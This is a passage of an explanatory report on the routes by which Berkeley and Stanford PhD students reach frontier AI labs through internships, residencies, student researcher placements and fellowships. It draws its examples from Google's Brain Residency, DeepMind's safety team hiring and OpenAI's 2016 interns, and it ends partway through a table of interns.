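# Internships, residencies and fellowships as routes from Berkeley and Stanford doctoral programs into frontier AI labs

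## Why labs hire researchers through trial periods

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose research arms Google Brain and DeepMind merged in 2023. All three have recruited some of their researchers through temporary posts, such as internships, residencies and fellowships. These posts last from a few months to a year or more, and newcomers work on a real project before any offer of a permanent job. Doctoral students from Berkeley and Stanford are natural candidates because both universities have strong machine learning groups and are close to the labs' Californian offices.

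Some of the students who took this route went on to join safety teams, which work mainly on preventing harmful or unintended model behavior. These teams study alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it), robustness and dangerous capabilities. It is easy to show that some students joined such teams, but much harder to establish how many did or whether the placements contributed.

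### The doctorate and its summers

A computer science doctorate in the United States usually takes five or six years, and students normally pay no tuition. A professor, called the advisor, supervises the student's research and often pays the student from research funds. Finding an advisor is the main task of the first year. Berkeley's department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences gives new students two semesters to find one, and those who don't cannot continue, according to its *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024). Stanford students search through a series of trials, working with one professor each quarter.

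After that, the student takes courses, does some teaching and takes a qualifying examination, in which professors judge whether the student is ready for dissertation work. The student then proposes a thesis and spends the remaining time on it. The deadlines below come from the Berkeley handbook and Stanford Computer Science's PhD progress guidelines.

| Stage | Berkeley | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
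| Permanent advisor | End of second semester | Spring quarter of year 1 |
| First hurdle | Oral preliminary exam by third semester | Breadth courses and candidacy by end of year 2 |
| Qualifying exam | Within six semesters; computer science students usually by end of year 4 | Spring of year 3 |
| Thesis proposal | End of tenth semester | Spring of year 4 |
| Finish | Target of 11 semesters | Oral exam a quarter before the degree; timeline of five years |

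A doctorate that takes eleven semesters includes five summers. Most students in UC Berkeley's EECS department spend them on campus working for faculty, while others spend one or more at an industrial or government laboratory. An advisor may recommend an internship for academic or financial reasons, though the department warns that it could delay the student's research. A full-time lab job is hard to fit into the semester. Students must take at least 12 units every fall and spring, and the department tells entrants that most advisors expect a pace that discourages outside work in industry, especially in the early years. By the fourth summer, students have mostly finished their courses and may have papers to show, so a serious trial at a lab is more likely in the later summers.

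During the placement the student works for the company. The company therefore owns everything the student develops there, as Huang, a director of research initiatives at Stanford Computer Science, notes in the slides *PhD students working in industry as a part of their PhD studies* (2022). A thesis chapter based on the summer's work depends on what the company will release.

International students also need permission to work. Those on the F-1 visa, the ordinary American student visa, can take internships through Curricular Practical Training (CPT), which their university authorizes. Stanford Computer Science's *Curricular Practical Training* has allowed full-time internships only in the summer quarter, and at most three. It also excludes students who have moved to the registration status for those with only the dissertation and its defense left. That exclusion matters because a trial in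 the last year would lead most directly to a job.

In August 2026 federal officials nearly closed the internship route to international students. The Student and Exchange Visitor Program, which certifies universities to enroll foreign students, told universities to authorize only training that a degree requires of every student. Previously, an elective internship also qualified if the student earned academic credit for it, according to the universities' lawsuit as reported in Higher Ed Dive's *DHS sued over guidance restricting training program for international students*. Neither Berkeley nor Stanford lists an internship among the main requirements of its computer science doctorate, so a summer internship at a lab would not have qualified under the new guidance.

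Berkeley suspended new authorizations, according to KTVU's *UC Berkeley suspends some international internships after threats from feds*. On November 17 a federal judge stayed the guidance nationwide while the case continues. She found that the universities would probably succeed because officials had dropped a position dating from 1991 without acknowledging or explaining the change, according to a summary by the law firm Jackson Lewis, *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026). The day before, another judge in the same court had struck down a rule that would have limited foreign students to fixed stays of about four years, which is shorter than either department's timetable.

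### Four kinds of placement

Labs use the words "intern," "resident" and "fellow" loosely, and a program's terms can change from year to year. The differences that matter for a doctoral student are who employs the participant, whether the participant stays enrolled, and what everyone expects to happen when the program ends.

| Placement | Employer | Enrollment | Usual length | Expected exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
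| Internship | The lab | Student | About three months, mostly in summer | Back to the university |
| Student researcher | Google | Student | A summer, often longer | Back to the university |
| Residency | The lab | Usually not a student | Several months to a year or more | A job at the lab or elsewhere, or graduate school |
| Fellowship | Varies; sometimes an outside organization | Varies | Several months | Open; the lab may make an offer |

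Google uses the term "student researcher" for an enrolled student who joins a research team under a host, the Google researcher who proposes or approves the project and supervises it. Residencies began largely as a way for people trained in other fields, such as physics or software engineering, to enter machine learning. A fellow takes part in a funded research program with mentors from a lab, but the lab does not necessarily employ them. Participants in Anthropic's safety fellowship, for example, are not Anthropic employees.

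An intern goes back in September to the same advisor and funding. A Berkeley doctoral student who wanted a year-long residency closed to enrolled students would have to withdraw, and UC Berkeley EECS does not guarantee readmission. To return, the student would have to reapply with a letter from a professor willing to provide supervision and financial support. Such a residency therefore suits people before or after a doctorate, and counting residents will miss most of the students who tried out a lab during their degrees.

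### What months of joint work reveal

Labs hire researchers mainly for their judgment about experiments. Computing time is expensive and many ideas fail, so a researcher's value depends heavily on which ideas they try and how soon they give up on bad ones. It also depends on whether colleagues can build on their code and want to work with them. Job applications usually give only indirect evidence of these qualities.

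A paper often has several authors, reports only the experiments they decided to keep, and rarely shows whether the applicant chose the question. Stanford Computer Science's PhD advising guide says that some advisors give students complete control, others take the phrase "research assistant" literally and make most of the important decisions themselves, and most fall somewhere in between. Two applicants with equally good papers may therefore have had very different amounts of practice in making those decisions.

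In a day of interviews, a candidate can write code, solve problems that have known answers and explain past work, but interviewers can't watch the candidate spend three weeks on an idea that is going nowhere. The candidate's advisor has seen that happen, so the advisor's recommendation is useful, but advisors also want their students to find work. Huang lists jobs for doctoral students as one of the things professors gain from these arrangements.

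During a placement, a lab researcher supervises the student's work as the advisor did. The host sees the false starts as well as the final result, and can ask teammates what the student was like to work with. The student learns how much freedom the lab's researchers have, what happens to projects when priorities shift, and whether the people are good company. Huang says students also find out what it is like to work in teams instead of alone, and under quarterly pressure instead of on the academic calendar. Labor economists call a job an "experience good" because neither side can judge the match well until the work has begun. If the match is poor, the placement ends when its fixed term does, without anyone being fired.

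Stanford's first-year rotations follow the same logic. A student works with one professor for a quarter, which helps both decide whether to continue together. The department and the host professor each pay half the cost of the student's assistantship, according to Stanford Computer Science's *PhD* FAQ. A second quarter with the same professor counts as a permanent match.

A hypothetical example shows what a lab might gain from a trial period. Suppose interviews select 50 people for a program, of whom 30 would make good permanent researchers. If the lab hired all 50 outright, 60% of its hires would be good. If it gives them a placement first, and hosts judge four out of five people correctly in each group, it makes offers to 24 of the 30 good researchers and 4 of the other 20. Good researchers then receive 86% of the 28 offers. However, the lab also turns away six good researchers, pays 50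 salaries for a few months, and uses the hosts' time.

How well hosts judge researchers is unknown. No lab appears to have published a comparison of researchers hired after a placement with those hired from interviews alone, and a Stanford rotation is only an analogy. Twelve weeks gives a host little research to judge, and a project can fail because the host picked a bad problem. Researchers on a trial placement may choose safe, showy work that they would not choose later. Hosts may also favor people who think like them.

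Labs also have other motives for running placements. Huang lists insight into the latest research, contacts with the advisor and the department, and a reputation among other students as benefits to companies, but does not list hiring the student. A placement program is therefore weak evidence that a lab uses it to screen future staff, and job offers to participants are better evidence.

### Offers, hires and causes

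A program's conversion rate is the share of its participants who later take a permanent job at the lab running it. People often confuse this with the offer rate, the share who receive an offer. In the invented example, 28 of the 50 participants received offers, an offer rate of 56%. If 21 of them accept, the conversion rate is 42%. The lab could also accurately report that 75% of its offers were accepted, which sounds better than either figure.

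The date of the count matters especially for doctoral students, who often have a degree to finish. If 9 of the 21 start within a year and the other 12 start after graduating, a count at the end of the first year gives 18%. Interns could have a lower early figure than residents simply because they went back to finish their degrees.

Even an accurate conversion rate does not measure a program's effect, because labs choose participants who look employable from large pools of applicants. Perhaps 15 of the 21 would have got jobs at the same lab by applying in the ordinary way. If so, their hiring is a selection effect, and the program added at most the other six.

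The same caution applies to safety work. A program steers a participant into safety research only if that person would otherwise have done something else. If 8 of the 21 join safety teams, but 6 of those 8 had already settled on safety research when they applied, the program steered at most two people, and those two might have chosen safety research without it.

### What a traceable career can prove

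Comparing the programs requires knowing who could enter, what the work tested, who decided on an offer, how many participants stayed, how many went into safety research, and which Berkeley or Stanford students can be traced. Job postings show who could apply but give little information about who got in. Participants' accounts are the best guide to daily work and supervision, though people who enjoyed a program are probably more likely to write about it. Totals usually come only from the lab, which has an interest in its program looking successful.

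Neither university appears to publish outcomes for the doctoral students it sends to labs, so most of the evidence linking internships, residencies and fellowships to Berkeley and Stanford comes from individual careers. A single career can prove that a route existed. If a Berkeley student interned at a lab while enrolled and joined its staff after graduating, then the lab admitted such students and hired at least one of them. The dates matter, because someone who finished a Berkeley degree years before a residency, or began a Stanford doctorate after one, did not use the residency to move from the doctoral program into the lab.

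However many such careers are known, they can't be used to calculate a hiring rate without the total number of participants. Five known hires could come from a program that took six Berkeley students or sixty. The known cases are also a skewed sample. Former interns who stay at a famous lab appear on its papers and give talks under its name, while those who disliked the internship and took jobs in another industry may leave it off their public profiles.

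## The Google Brain Residency

Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, launched a year-long residency in October 2015. The first 27 residents arrived in Mountain View, California, in June 2016. Most detailed evidence about the program concerns this class.

*The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) gives the size of the 2017 class as 35, while Jeff Dean, who led the Brain team, put it at 36. By the next intake, Google had expanded the program beyond the Brain team and renamed it the Google AI Residency. Residents could choose between Brain, a group working on machine perception, and Google AI's New York office. By November 2019 the program had nearly 100 residents at nine locations, according to *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*, written by its manager (Meckley, 2019). Residents in the next cycle could extend their stay from 12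 months to as many as 18. A resident in 2019 might therefore have worked on healthcare in an office far from the Brain team, so the experience of the 2016 class may be a poor guide to the 2019 program.

### Who could enter

Applicants could hold a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree in a technical field, or have equivalent experience. Dean's (2017) call for applications, headed *Submit your application by Friday, January 13th 2017*, required current students to graduate before the residency began, which ruled out anyone in the middle of a doctorate.

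Doctoral students could still come as interns. The Brain team hosted more than 50 interns a year, almost twice as many people as in the first residency class. According to *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* (Dean, 2017), interns co-wrote roughly a quarter of the group's 2017 publications up to September, usually as the main author. An internship was therefore the likelier way to try out the lab during a doctorate.

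Google asked applicants to the residency for evidence of programming skill and the necessary coursework, but did not require a record in machine learning. In a flyer for the 2018 intake, it invited people with research experience in another field, such as physics or bioinformatics, and people with little research experience. According to *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017), the 2016 class included people with years in industry and new graduates with degrees from the bachelor's to the doctorate, in subjects from computer science to neuroscience. One of the new graduates, Akosua Busia, had just finished a bachelor's degree at Stanford.

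Selection took about six months. For the 2018 intake, applications opened on October 2, 2017 and closed on January 8. Interviews followed in February and March, and successful applicants heard by early April. Google also offered to sponsor visas for eligible applicants, which mattered to foreign graduates because universities can authorize internship work only for enrolled students.

Google told applicants when the interviews would take place but did not explain in its public guidance what the interviews tested. It also does not appear to have published the number of applicants, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

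### How the year worked

Residents spent their first two weeks on company orientation and introductory classes in deep learning. Each then completed a one-week project. Meanwhile, they met researchers on the team and chose longer projects and mentors. They could pick from a list of proposed projects or suggest their own, and Google encouraged a mix of short and long projects.

A resident's choice of project determined their mentor. Residents could have several mentors at once and change them as projects ended. This was an advantage over a summer internship with one host. If a mentor picked a bad problem and the project failed, the resident had time to work on something else with someone else, and more than one researcher could judge the results.

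Colin Raffel joined the 2016 class straight after a doctorate on machine learning for music. In his account, he compares the residency to an early year of a doctorate for a newcomer, or a later year for someone with research experience. He usually read papers for an hour or two in the morning, then wrote code and ran experiments. Several people acted as his advisor. The main differences from university were the number of experts nearby and the computing power. As a student he had spent a lot of time getting the most out of a single GPU, the type of chip used to train neural networks, but at Google he could run experiments on dozens or even hundreds.

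Raffel's first project went badly. He wanted a model to find structure in a sequence, such as the words and sentences in a string of characters. The model kept or dropped each item, passing a shorter sequence to the next stage. He found a way to train it with standard methods, but got good results only on a toy problem. On a speech recognition benchmark, its error rate was about 30%, compared with about 17% for the best systems. He wrote up the idea as a short workshop paper anyway.

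Raffel suspected part of the trouble was that the model had to settle its keep-or-drop probabilities before it produced any output. He therefore applied the idea to attention, the mechanism that lets a model choose which parts of its input to use for each part of its output. Standard attention goes over the entire input for each part of the output, so it is slow on long inputs and cannot start until the input is complete. Raffel's version only moves forward through the input, so the model can produce output while the input is still arriving. He implemented it in four codebases, and the work became a paper at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences.

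Colleagues who watched both projects saw Raffel give up on a model that didn't work, form a theory of why it had failed, and reuse the part that was sound. They could not have learned all this from the ICML paper alone. They also saw how he treated possible rivals. When some fellow residents and other colleagues were developing a very similar model, he tested their method on a sentence summarization task. It did not beat a simple model without attention, but the failure helped both sides understand how their training methods differed.

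Raffel's account is favorable. He wrote it after deciding to stay, and Google linked to it from its page advertising the residency. He also arrived with a doctorate, so his experience shows little about how the program treated people new to research.

### From resident to employee

Raffel had planned to take a postdoc but changed his mind because he thought Brain's researchers had more freedom than those at any other lab he knew. Another resident had just written a paper on chemistry, and as far as Raffel could tell, nobody at Brain had to do research to benefit a particular product. He stayed as a research scientist and said that "fortunately Google is on board with this decision."

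He joined a group led by Ian Goodfellow, where he expected to spend much of his time on machine learning security and on training models to resist inputs designed to fool them. He does not describe a formal review or name the person who approved the job. A team leader's wish to have a resident may have mattered a lot, but one account can't establish that.

Luke Metz and Yun Liu, who wrote Google's report on the first year, had been residents. By then Metz was a research associate and Liu a software engineer. Counting Raffel, former residents stayed on in at least three kinds of job, and not all of them became research scientists.

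Metz and Liu wrote that "many" of the 27 residents in the 2016 class stayed on the Brain team as full-time employees, while others started doctorates. Two years later, Meckley also wrote that "many" residents had become Google researchers. Google does not appear to have published a number, so the conversion rate cannot be calculated. The share of residents who received offers is also unknown.

### Leaving Google for Stanford and Berkeley

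Metz and Liu list Stanford, Berkeley, Cornell, Oxford, New York University, Toronto and Carnegie Mellon as universities where residents went for doctorates. These residents completed the program before their doctorates, and it gave them research experience, published papers and mentors who could recommend them, all of which help in an application to a competitive department.

Melody Guan is the clearest Stanford case. She had studied statistics, physics and chemistry, and the residency was her first exposure to deep learning and serious programming. During the year she worked on computer vision, language, reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) and theory. Google credits her with two papers in its list of residency publications. The first was about a form of attention that needs less computation. The second, written with Geoffrey Hinton and two others, found that a classifier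 improves if it models each labeler's judgments separately.

Guan had intended to do a doctorate in statistics, but by her own account the residency spurred her to enter Stanford's computer science program in the fall of 2017. Google published her statement in a post that also advertised the next intake, so the company had reason to choose an enthusiastic one. Still, the statement specifies what changed, which is rare in accounts of these programs, and it is good evidence that the residency moved her toward computer science.

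Melody Guan's later work on AI safety is not evidence that the residency moved her toward the field. Her work listed on Stanford HAI's *Melody Guan* page concerns deleting people's data from trained models and judging surgeons' skill from video. The first topic is close to privacy, but neither is mainly about preventing harmful behavior by a model. In December 2024, more than seven years after her residency, Guan was the first author of OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. By then she had been through a Stanford program and joined OpenAI, and either could have influenced her choice of field more than the year at Google.

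Kelvin Xu went from the residency to a doctorate at Berkeley. He was already well trained in deep learning when he joined the 2016 class, having earned a master's degree at the University of Montreal under Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. As a resident, he wrote a paper with Sergey Levine on teaching robots by imitation. Levine joined Berkeley's faculty that fall, according to GESDA's *Sergey Levine* (2025), and later became Xu's doctoral advisor.

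Xu had therefore worked with his advisor before the usual first-year search for one began. The residency may have led to the match, although Xu could have applied to work with Levine anyway. A mentor at Google could also be a professor with openings for doctoral students.

Xu then returned to the company. On his website, he describes his work at Google DeepMind as pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He led work for Gemini 1.5 on scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more data and computing power. He also trained some of the first preference models for Bard, Google's chatbot. A preference model learns which answers people prefer, and labs use such models to make chatbots both safer and more useful. Xu emphasizes useful systems, and his later papers listed in ML Anthology's *Xu, Kelvin* cover subjects such as reinforcement learning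 and better problem-solving, so his career is poor evidence of a route into safety work.

In the year after his residency, he would have been counted among those who left for a doctorate, but today he would be counted as working at Google. Google hired him the second time after he had earned a Berkeley doctorate, so the residency alone cannot fairly be given credit for it.

### What the 2016 class worked on

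After seven months, the class had submitted 21 papers, including 14 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. By July 2017 they had published more than 30, including 15 at ICLR and 11 at ICML, and had 18 more under review. In September, Dean said more than 40 papers had been accepted.

Google's list of residency publications from 2016 and 2017 has 43 entries. Eleven are workshop papers, which usually get lighter review than full conference papers, and four are preprints. Residents wrote most of the 43 with experienced Brain researchers, so the total also reflects their mentors' ideas and skills. The table below sorts the publications by main topic.

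| Main topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Generating or adapting images, drawings and sound | 9 |
| Network architectures, memory and transfer between tasks | 7 |
| Training methods and theory | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning and robotics | 6 |
| Language and other sequences | 5 |
| Automated design and optimization | 4 |
| Science and medicine | 4 |
| Interpretability | 2 |
| Robustness | 0 |
| Other safety research | 0 |

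The two interpretability papers make up about 5% of the list. *Intelligible Language Modeling with Input Switched Affine Networks* describes a language model built so that people can follow how it reaches its predictions. *Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network* presents ways to see what a model is doing as it generates handwriting.

Four other papers are borderline. One explains why image generators produce checkerboard patterns, and another penalizes networks for being too confident. A third takes a technique first used to visualize what image networks have learned and applies it to sound, and a fourth adapts image models to data unlike their training data. Including all four would bring the total to six, or 14%. Searching for the word "alignment" would be misleading, because it finds *Explaining the Learning Dynamics of Direct Feedback Alignment*, which is about a way of training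 networks, and *Online and Linear-Time Attention by Enforcing Monotonic Alignments*, which is Raffel's paper on attention.

The mentors' later careers look more relevant to safety than the residents' papers do. Chris Olah, a mentor who co-wrote four of the 43 papers, helped found Distill, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning. He later co-founded Anthropic, led its interpretability research and became a leading safety researcher. Only one of his four papers with residents, the one on handwriting, is classed as interpretability here. Two others are about image generation, and one is about changing a model's behavior after training.

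Safety topics are easier to find in the 2017 class. Google (2018) highlighted four papers from that class. One showed that images altered to fool computer vision can also fool people who see them only briefly, and another presented a method for teaching robots to avoid actions they could not undo. Google chose these examples, so they can't show what share of the class worked on safety.

At least one resident from that class, Julius Adebayo, had focused on bias, interpretability, privacy and security in machine learning before the residency, according to a profile published by Google (2017). Any work he did on those topics at Google would therefore be weak evidence that the residency had steered him toward them.

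### The last intake

The residency seems to have ended with the class due to start in 2020. The best evidence is *Awesome AI Residency Programs* (dangkhoasdc, 2018), a list kept by volunteers on GitHub. It gives December 19, 2019 as the application deadline for that class and has no entry for the Google AI Residency in any later year. In 2022 and 2023 the volunteers were still adding programs at other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so they would probably have noticed another Google intake.

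Google does not appear to have announced the residency's end or given a reason. The pandemic began within months of the deadline and may have disrupted a program that depended on people working side by side, but no public statement from Google supports that explanation.

The Google Brain Residency was a different program from Google's Engineering Residency, which was for entry-level engineers from underrepresented backgrounds. *Google drops engineering residency after protests over 'inequities'* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reports that Google decided to close the engineering program after participants complained of "systemic pay inequities." The article does not cover what happened to the AI residency.

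People who had finished one degree and not begun another lost the most when the residency ended. Google's current student researcher placements require enrollment in a bachelor's, master's or doctoral program, according to Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program*, so Guan could not have used one for a year between degrees.

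## Google's student researcher placements

Doctoral students can join Google's research teams through the summer research internship or the Student Researcher Program. The internship is older and runs only in summer, while student researchers can start at other times of year and stay longer. Google does not allow student researchers in the United States to move directly into a permanent job, but its current advertisement for summer interns does not include this restriction.

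### Current terms

Under the general terms on Google DeepMind's program page for the 2025–2026 cycle, a placement lasts 12 to 24 weeks, and the student works at least four days a week in person at a Google office. Applicants choose a degree level and a location, not a team, and Google considers them for every suitable position at Google DeepMind, Google Research and its other AI teams.

Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Fall 2026* (2026), the advertisement for doctoral students in the United States, has looser terms. The hours, length and amount of remote work depend on the project and the host, so a student has to ask the host which terms apply. The difference is not recent, since Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Winter/Summer 2025* used the same wording.

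Google's summer research internship is a full-time position for doctoral students in their next-to-last year, according to the company's *Research Intern, PhD, Summer 2027* (2026).

| | Student researcher | Summer research intern |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 to 24 weeks on DeepMind's page; set by project and host in the doctoral posting | 12 to 14 weeks |
| Hours | At least four days a week on DeepMind's page; flexible in the doctoral posting | Full time |
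| Start | August to December for the fall 2026 intake | Summer |
| Intended for | Doctoral students not seeking a full-time job straight afterwards | Doctoral students in their next-to-last year |
| Direct move to a permanent job | Ruled out | Not mentioned |
| Pay in the United States | $118,000 to $157,000 a year | The same |

At that rate, a student earns roughly $27,000 to $36,000 for 12 weeks.

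A 24-week placement is too long for a summer, and one that starts in September overlaps with the fall term. Berkeley students must still enroll in at least 12 units that term, so they would need their advisor's help to combine the two. Stanford's computer science department allows international students to do full-time internships only in summer, and four days a week is well above the 20 hours that immigration rules treat as part-time. The longer placement is therefore easiest for American students who have finished their courses and whose advisors don't mind losing them for half a year.

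### How a host and a student meet

An applicant sends Google a CV and a transcript. Google reviews applications as they arrive and closes the posting early if all the projects are full. The number of places therefore depends on how many researchers have a project to offer, and even a strong student who applies late may find no places left. Applicants for the summer internship can wait more than 90 days for an answer. Google's recruiters may also contact an applicant they didn't choose at first if a different project suits them.

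Some researchers look for students themselves. Google DeepMind's *DeepMind Student Intern Interest Form* invited enrolled students to register for internships in London on machine learning, safety, security and privacy. The form is undated, but the name "Google DeepMind" places it in 2023 or later. Applicants had to describe their most exciting recent project and a project by someone else that they had enjoyed reading about, and explain why. The last question is an easy way to test judgment, which a transcript hardly shows.

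Google's interview for student researchers may be light. In an anonymous Glassdoor review, one person who accepted an offer in 2023 reported a single research interview, which covered language model architectures and their trade-offs, including how transformers differ from an older type of neural network. The candidate found the questions superficial. One review can't establish Google's usual practice, but a short interview would make sense if Google relied on the placement itself to judge the student.

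An advisor who also works at Google could make much of this unnecessary. Anca Dragan is the clearest current example for Berkeley students interested in safety. She directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is an associate professor at Berkeley, according to *Anca Dragan*, a profile by the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI. A professor in her position knows which teams have projects and what they find hard to hire for, and can recommend a student to colleagues who know her standards.

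It is harder to show that shared appointments have led to placements. Dragan's profile has no information about students she has placed at Google, and Kelvin Xu's connection with Sergey Levine ran in the opposite direction, from Google to Berkeley. Shared appointments also carry a risk for students, because a disagreement with a thesis supervisor who also has influence over a job at the lab could damage both the thesis and the job prospects.

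### The project, the paper and the return

Google places student researchers on projects that fit the company's research priorities. The doctoral posting does not specify who approves projects, but the host's needs determine the schedule and location, so the host probably has a large influence on the topic too. Google's first listed responsibility for summer interns is to develop and carry out a research agenda, while the only one listed for student researchers is to take part in research on large, real-world problems. These are stock phrases from job advertisements, and a good host may give either kind of student plenty of freedom.

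Two former doctoral interns described their work in interviews that Google chose for a blog aimed at students. One had worked with many colleagues on a way to share access to data online, which led to a paper at a major security conference, and described Google and the supervisors as very supportive of publishing (Google, 2014). The other said they had used many of the same machine learning methods as in their thesis, but on a separate project. That student also published a paper and enjoyed using computing systems that few universities could match. Because Google selected the interviews, unhappy interns were unlikely to appear.

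Publishing at Google may have become harder since then. Nicholas Carlini, who worked there from 2018 to 2025, reported that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he blamed DeepMind's leadership and said he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through. Carlini worked on security and privacy, where a paper can expose weaknesses in a company's own products, so students on other topics may have less trouble. But he was an established employee, and a student who leaves after 12 weeks has little chance to push a paper through a slow review. Without permission to publish, the work may be of no use in a thesis.

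Google prefers student researchers who are enrolled full time and will return to their degree program after the placement. By then, the host may have a good idea of whether to hire the student, but the student may have a year or more of the doctorate left. In that time, the host can change teams or leave Google, and the team can lose its budget for new staff.

### Whether a placement shortens hiring

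Google describes the fall 2026 program as "non-conversion eligible" and intends it for students who will not be looking for full-time work immediately afterwards. Recruiters use "conversion" to mean hiring an intern into a permanent job through the internship program, so, read plainly, the phrase means that student researchers cannot get a permanent job offer through the program.

The posting does not bar former student researchers from applying for permanent jobs later. They would have a Google researcher who could vouch for them, and perhaps a paper written with the team, which could help them get an interview. Google does not promise to let them skip any stage of hiring.

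The summer internship looks more like a trial for a job. Google aims it at students who will graduate about a year later, and the posting neither rules out conversion to a job nor promises an offer. The lack of a ban is weak evidence that Google makes many offers.

Google gives no intake or conversion figures on the program's page or in the two current doctoral postings. The Brain team's figure of more than 50 interns a year dates from 2017 and covers only one part of the company. Even a published conversion rate would need careful reading, because a student researcher who returned to Berkeley, graduated and got a job at Google through an ordinary application would count as a conversion under the definition used here, even though the program made no offer.

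### Three Berkeley careers

Nicholas Carlini, Rohin Shah and Scott Emmons all earned doctorates at Berkeley and then worked at Google on robustness or safety. None of the three has a documented student placement at Google, so their careers do not show that placements led to the jobs. They also do not show what happened to Stanford students.

Carlini has the best-documented connection. He finished his doctorate in the summer of 2018 with a thesis, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (Carlini, 2018), on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. He used his attacks to break 14 proposed defenses, and he built a malware detector that an attacker provably could not fool just by adding new functions to a malicious program. He joined Google Brain that year. His slides for the talk *Security (and Privacy) in Machine Learning*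 (Carlini, 2018) give his affiliation as "University of California, Berkeley (now Google Brain)."

Carlini worked on *The Secret Sharer* (2018) both before and after the move. The paper is about language models that memorize private details from their training text. He and his co-authors planted an invented secret, called a canary, in the training data. They then measured how much more likely it was, according to the trained model, than other sequences of the same kind. Standard methods for stopping a model from fitting its training data too closely did not help. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model and adds random noise during training, cut the measure of memorization from 31 to about 3 or less in the main comparison. Google also used the test on Smart Compose, Gmail's feature for suggesting how to finish a sentence.

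The first version of the paper appeared in February 2018, months before Carlini finished at Berkeley. In the 2019 version he listed both Berkeley and Google Brain as affiliations, and one of his co-authors worked at Google Brain. Someone who began the work as a student and finished it as an employee would normally list both, so the affiliations are not evidence of an internship. If the Google co-author was involved from the start, at least one Google researcher had worked with Carlini before the company hired him, and could have learned much of what a host learns about a student during a placement.

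Carlini does not mention a placement at Google in his thesis acknowledgments or in his account of joining the company. He may still have done one, since people don't always list every summer job. The evidence supports a research collaboration that overlapped with his move to Google, but it doesn't show what led to the job offer.

For Shah and Emmons, only the order of events is clear. Both did their doctorates at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on making AI systems safe and beneficial. Shah studied how an AI system could learn to help someone without knowing at first what that person wants, and also wrote a newsletter on alignment research. He then became a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, which he now leads. Emmons, whose advisor was Stuart Russell, co-founded FAR.AI before joining Google DeepMind to work on safety and alignment. Neither mentions a Google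 placement in his short biography, and a hiring team could have judged both on their public records in safety research without a placement.

### Students and DeepMind's safety teams

Google mentions neither safety nor alignment as a research area in its fall 2026 student researcher posting or its summer 2027 internship posting. This is weak evidence about the projects themselves, because each posting covers teams across the company, and a safety researcher could host a student who applied through a general posting. The summer posting does list privacy, the subject of Carlini's paper on memorization.

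Google has a permanent job with safety in its title, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Applicants need three years of experience in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research. Someone near the end of a doctorate might meet that requirement through research alone.

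DeepMind's main safety team advertised only permanent jobs in its 2022 and February 2025 calls for applicants. In 2022, applicants went through the company's standard hiring process, including a coding interview, according to *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment*. They also had to explain in writing why they wanted to work on alignment, because many applicants had shown no interest in it.

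Farquhar and Shah (2026) describe the current hiring process in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. Team members read each applicant's CV and short note, then hold a brief screening interview. A fairly small group goes on to about four more interviews, and a very small number reach the last round, where they meet possible teams. The process usually takes at least two months, and Farquhar and Shah do not offer former interns a shorter version. They say commitment to the team's mission is hard to judge from a CV unless the applicant has already worked on extreme risks from AI. A safety placement could therefore help a student through the first stage, even if all the interviews remain.

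The London interest form shows that at least one group at DeepMind sought students directly for work that included safety. It does not name the group, so the students may have worked with security and privacy researchers outside the main safety team.

Students can also work with the safety team without being employed by Google. About 10 members of the team supervised some 50 outside researchers over a year, which led to about 25 papers, according to the February 2025 call. Some of this work happens through MATS, a mentorship program for AI safety research independent of the labs. One mentor is a research scientist on the DeepMind team who had been a doctoral student working on interpretability, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*.

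Shah wants the team's own research to use what Google has and universities lack, such as large amounts of computing power, the best models and confidential knowledge. When team members want to study something important that needs none of these, he is more likely to suggest an outside collaboration. A student in such a collaboration gets months of supervision from a DeepMind researcher, but probably not the access to Google's models that would make a placement inside the company valuable.

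The mentor still sees how the student chooses experiments and deals with failure, much as a host does. Farquhar and Shah report that many of the team's alumni now work full time in safety. Some are at Google DeepMind, but many went to Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They give no numbers, so the share that Google hired is unknown.

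## OpenAI's interns of 2016

OpenAI took on its first temporary researchers within months of its launch in December 2015. It published short profiles of newcomers as they arrived and later named the former interns it had hired. Outsiders can therefore estimate what share of this group OpenAI later hired, which they can't do for Google's programs.

### Who came

In the spring of 2016, OpenAI published a staff announcement, *Team++*, introducing seven people who were joining for the summer. OpenAI expected some of them to keep collaborating after they returned to their universities. Six were students or early-career researchers, and the seventh, Eric Price, was already a professor at the University of Texas at Austin.

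Co-founder Greg Brockman introduced two more students alongside new staff in *Team update*. OpenAI's later *Team update* for August added five people who would be there for "a more limited period of time." One of them, Igor Mordatch, had finished his doctorate and was due to join Carnegie Mellon's faculty in 2017. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* shows that readers shared the two updates on the forum Hacker News on May 25 and August 16, so OpenAI probably published them around then.

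Without Price and Mordatch, the three announcements give 12 likely interns. Those from Berkeley and Stanford come first in the table.

| Intern | Stage | University | Earlier work | On staff by January 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student | Berkeley | Theory, AI safety | Yes |
| Rocky Duan | Doctoral student | Berkeley | Robotics, reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Jonathan Ho | Doctoral student | Stanford | Imitation learning | Yes |
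| Peter Chen | Not given | Not given | Reinforcement learning | Yes |
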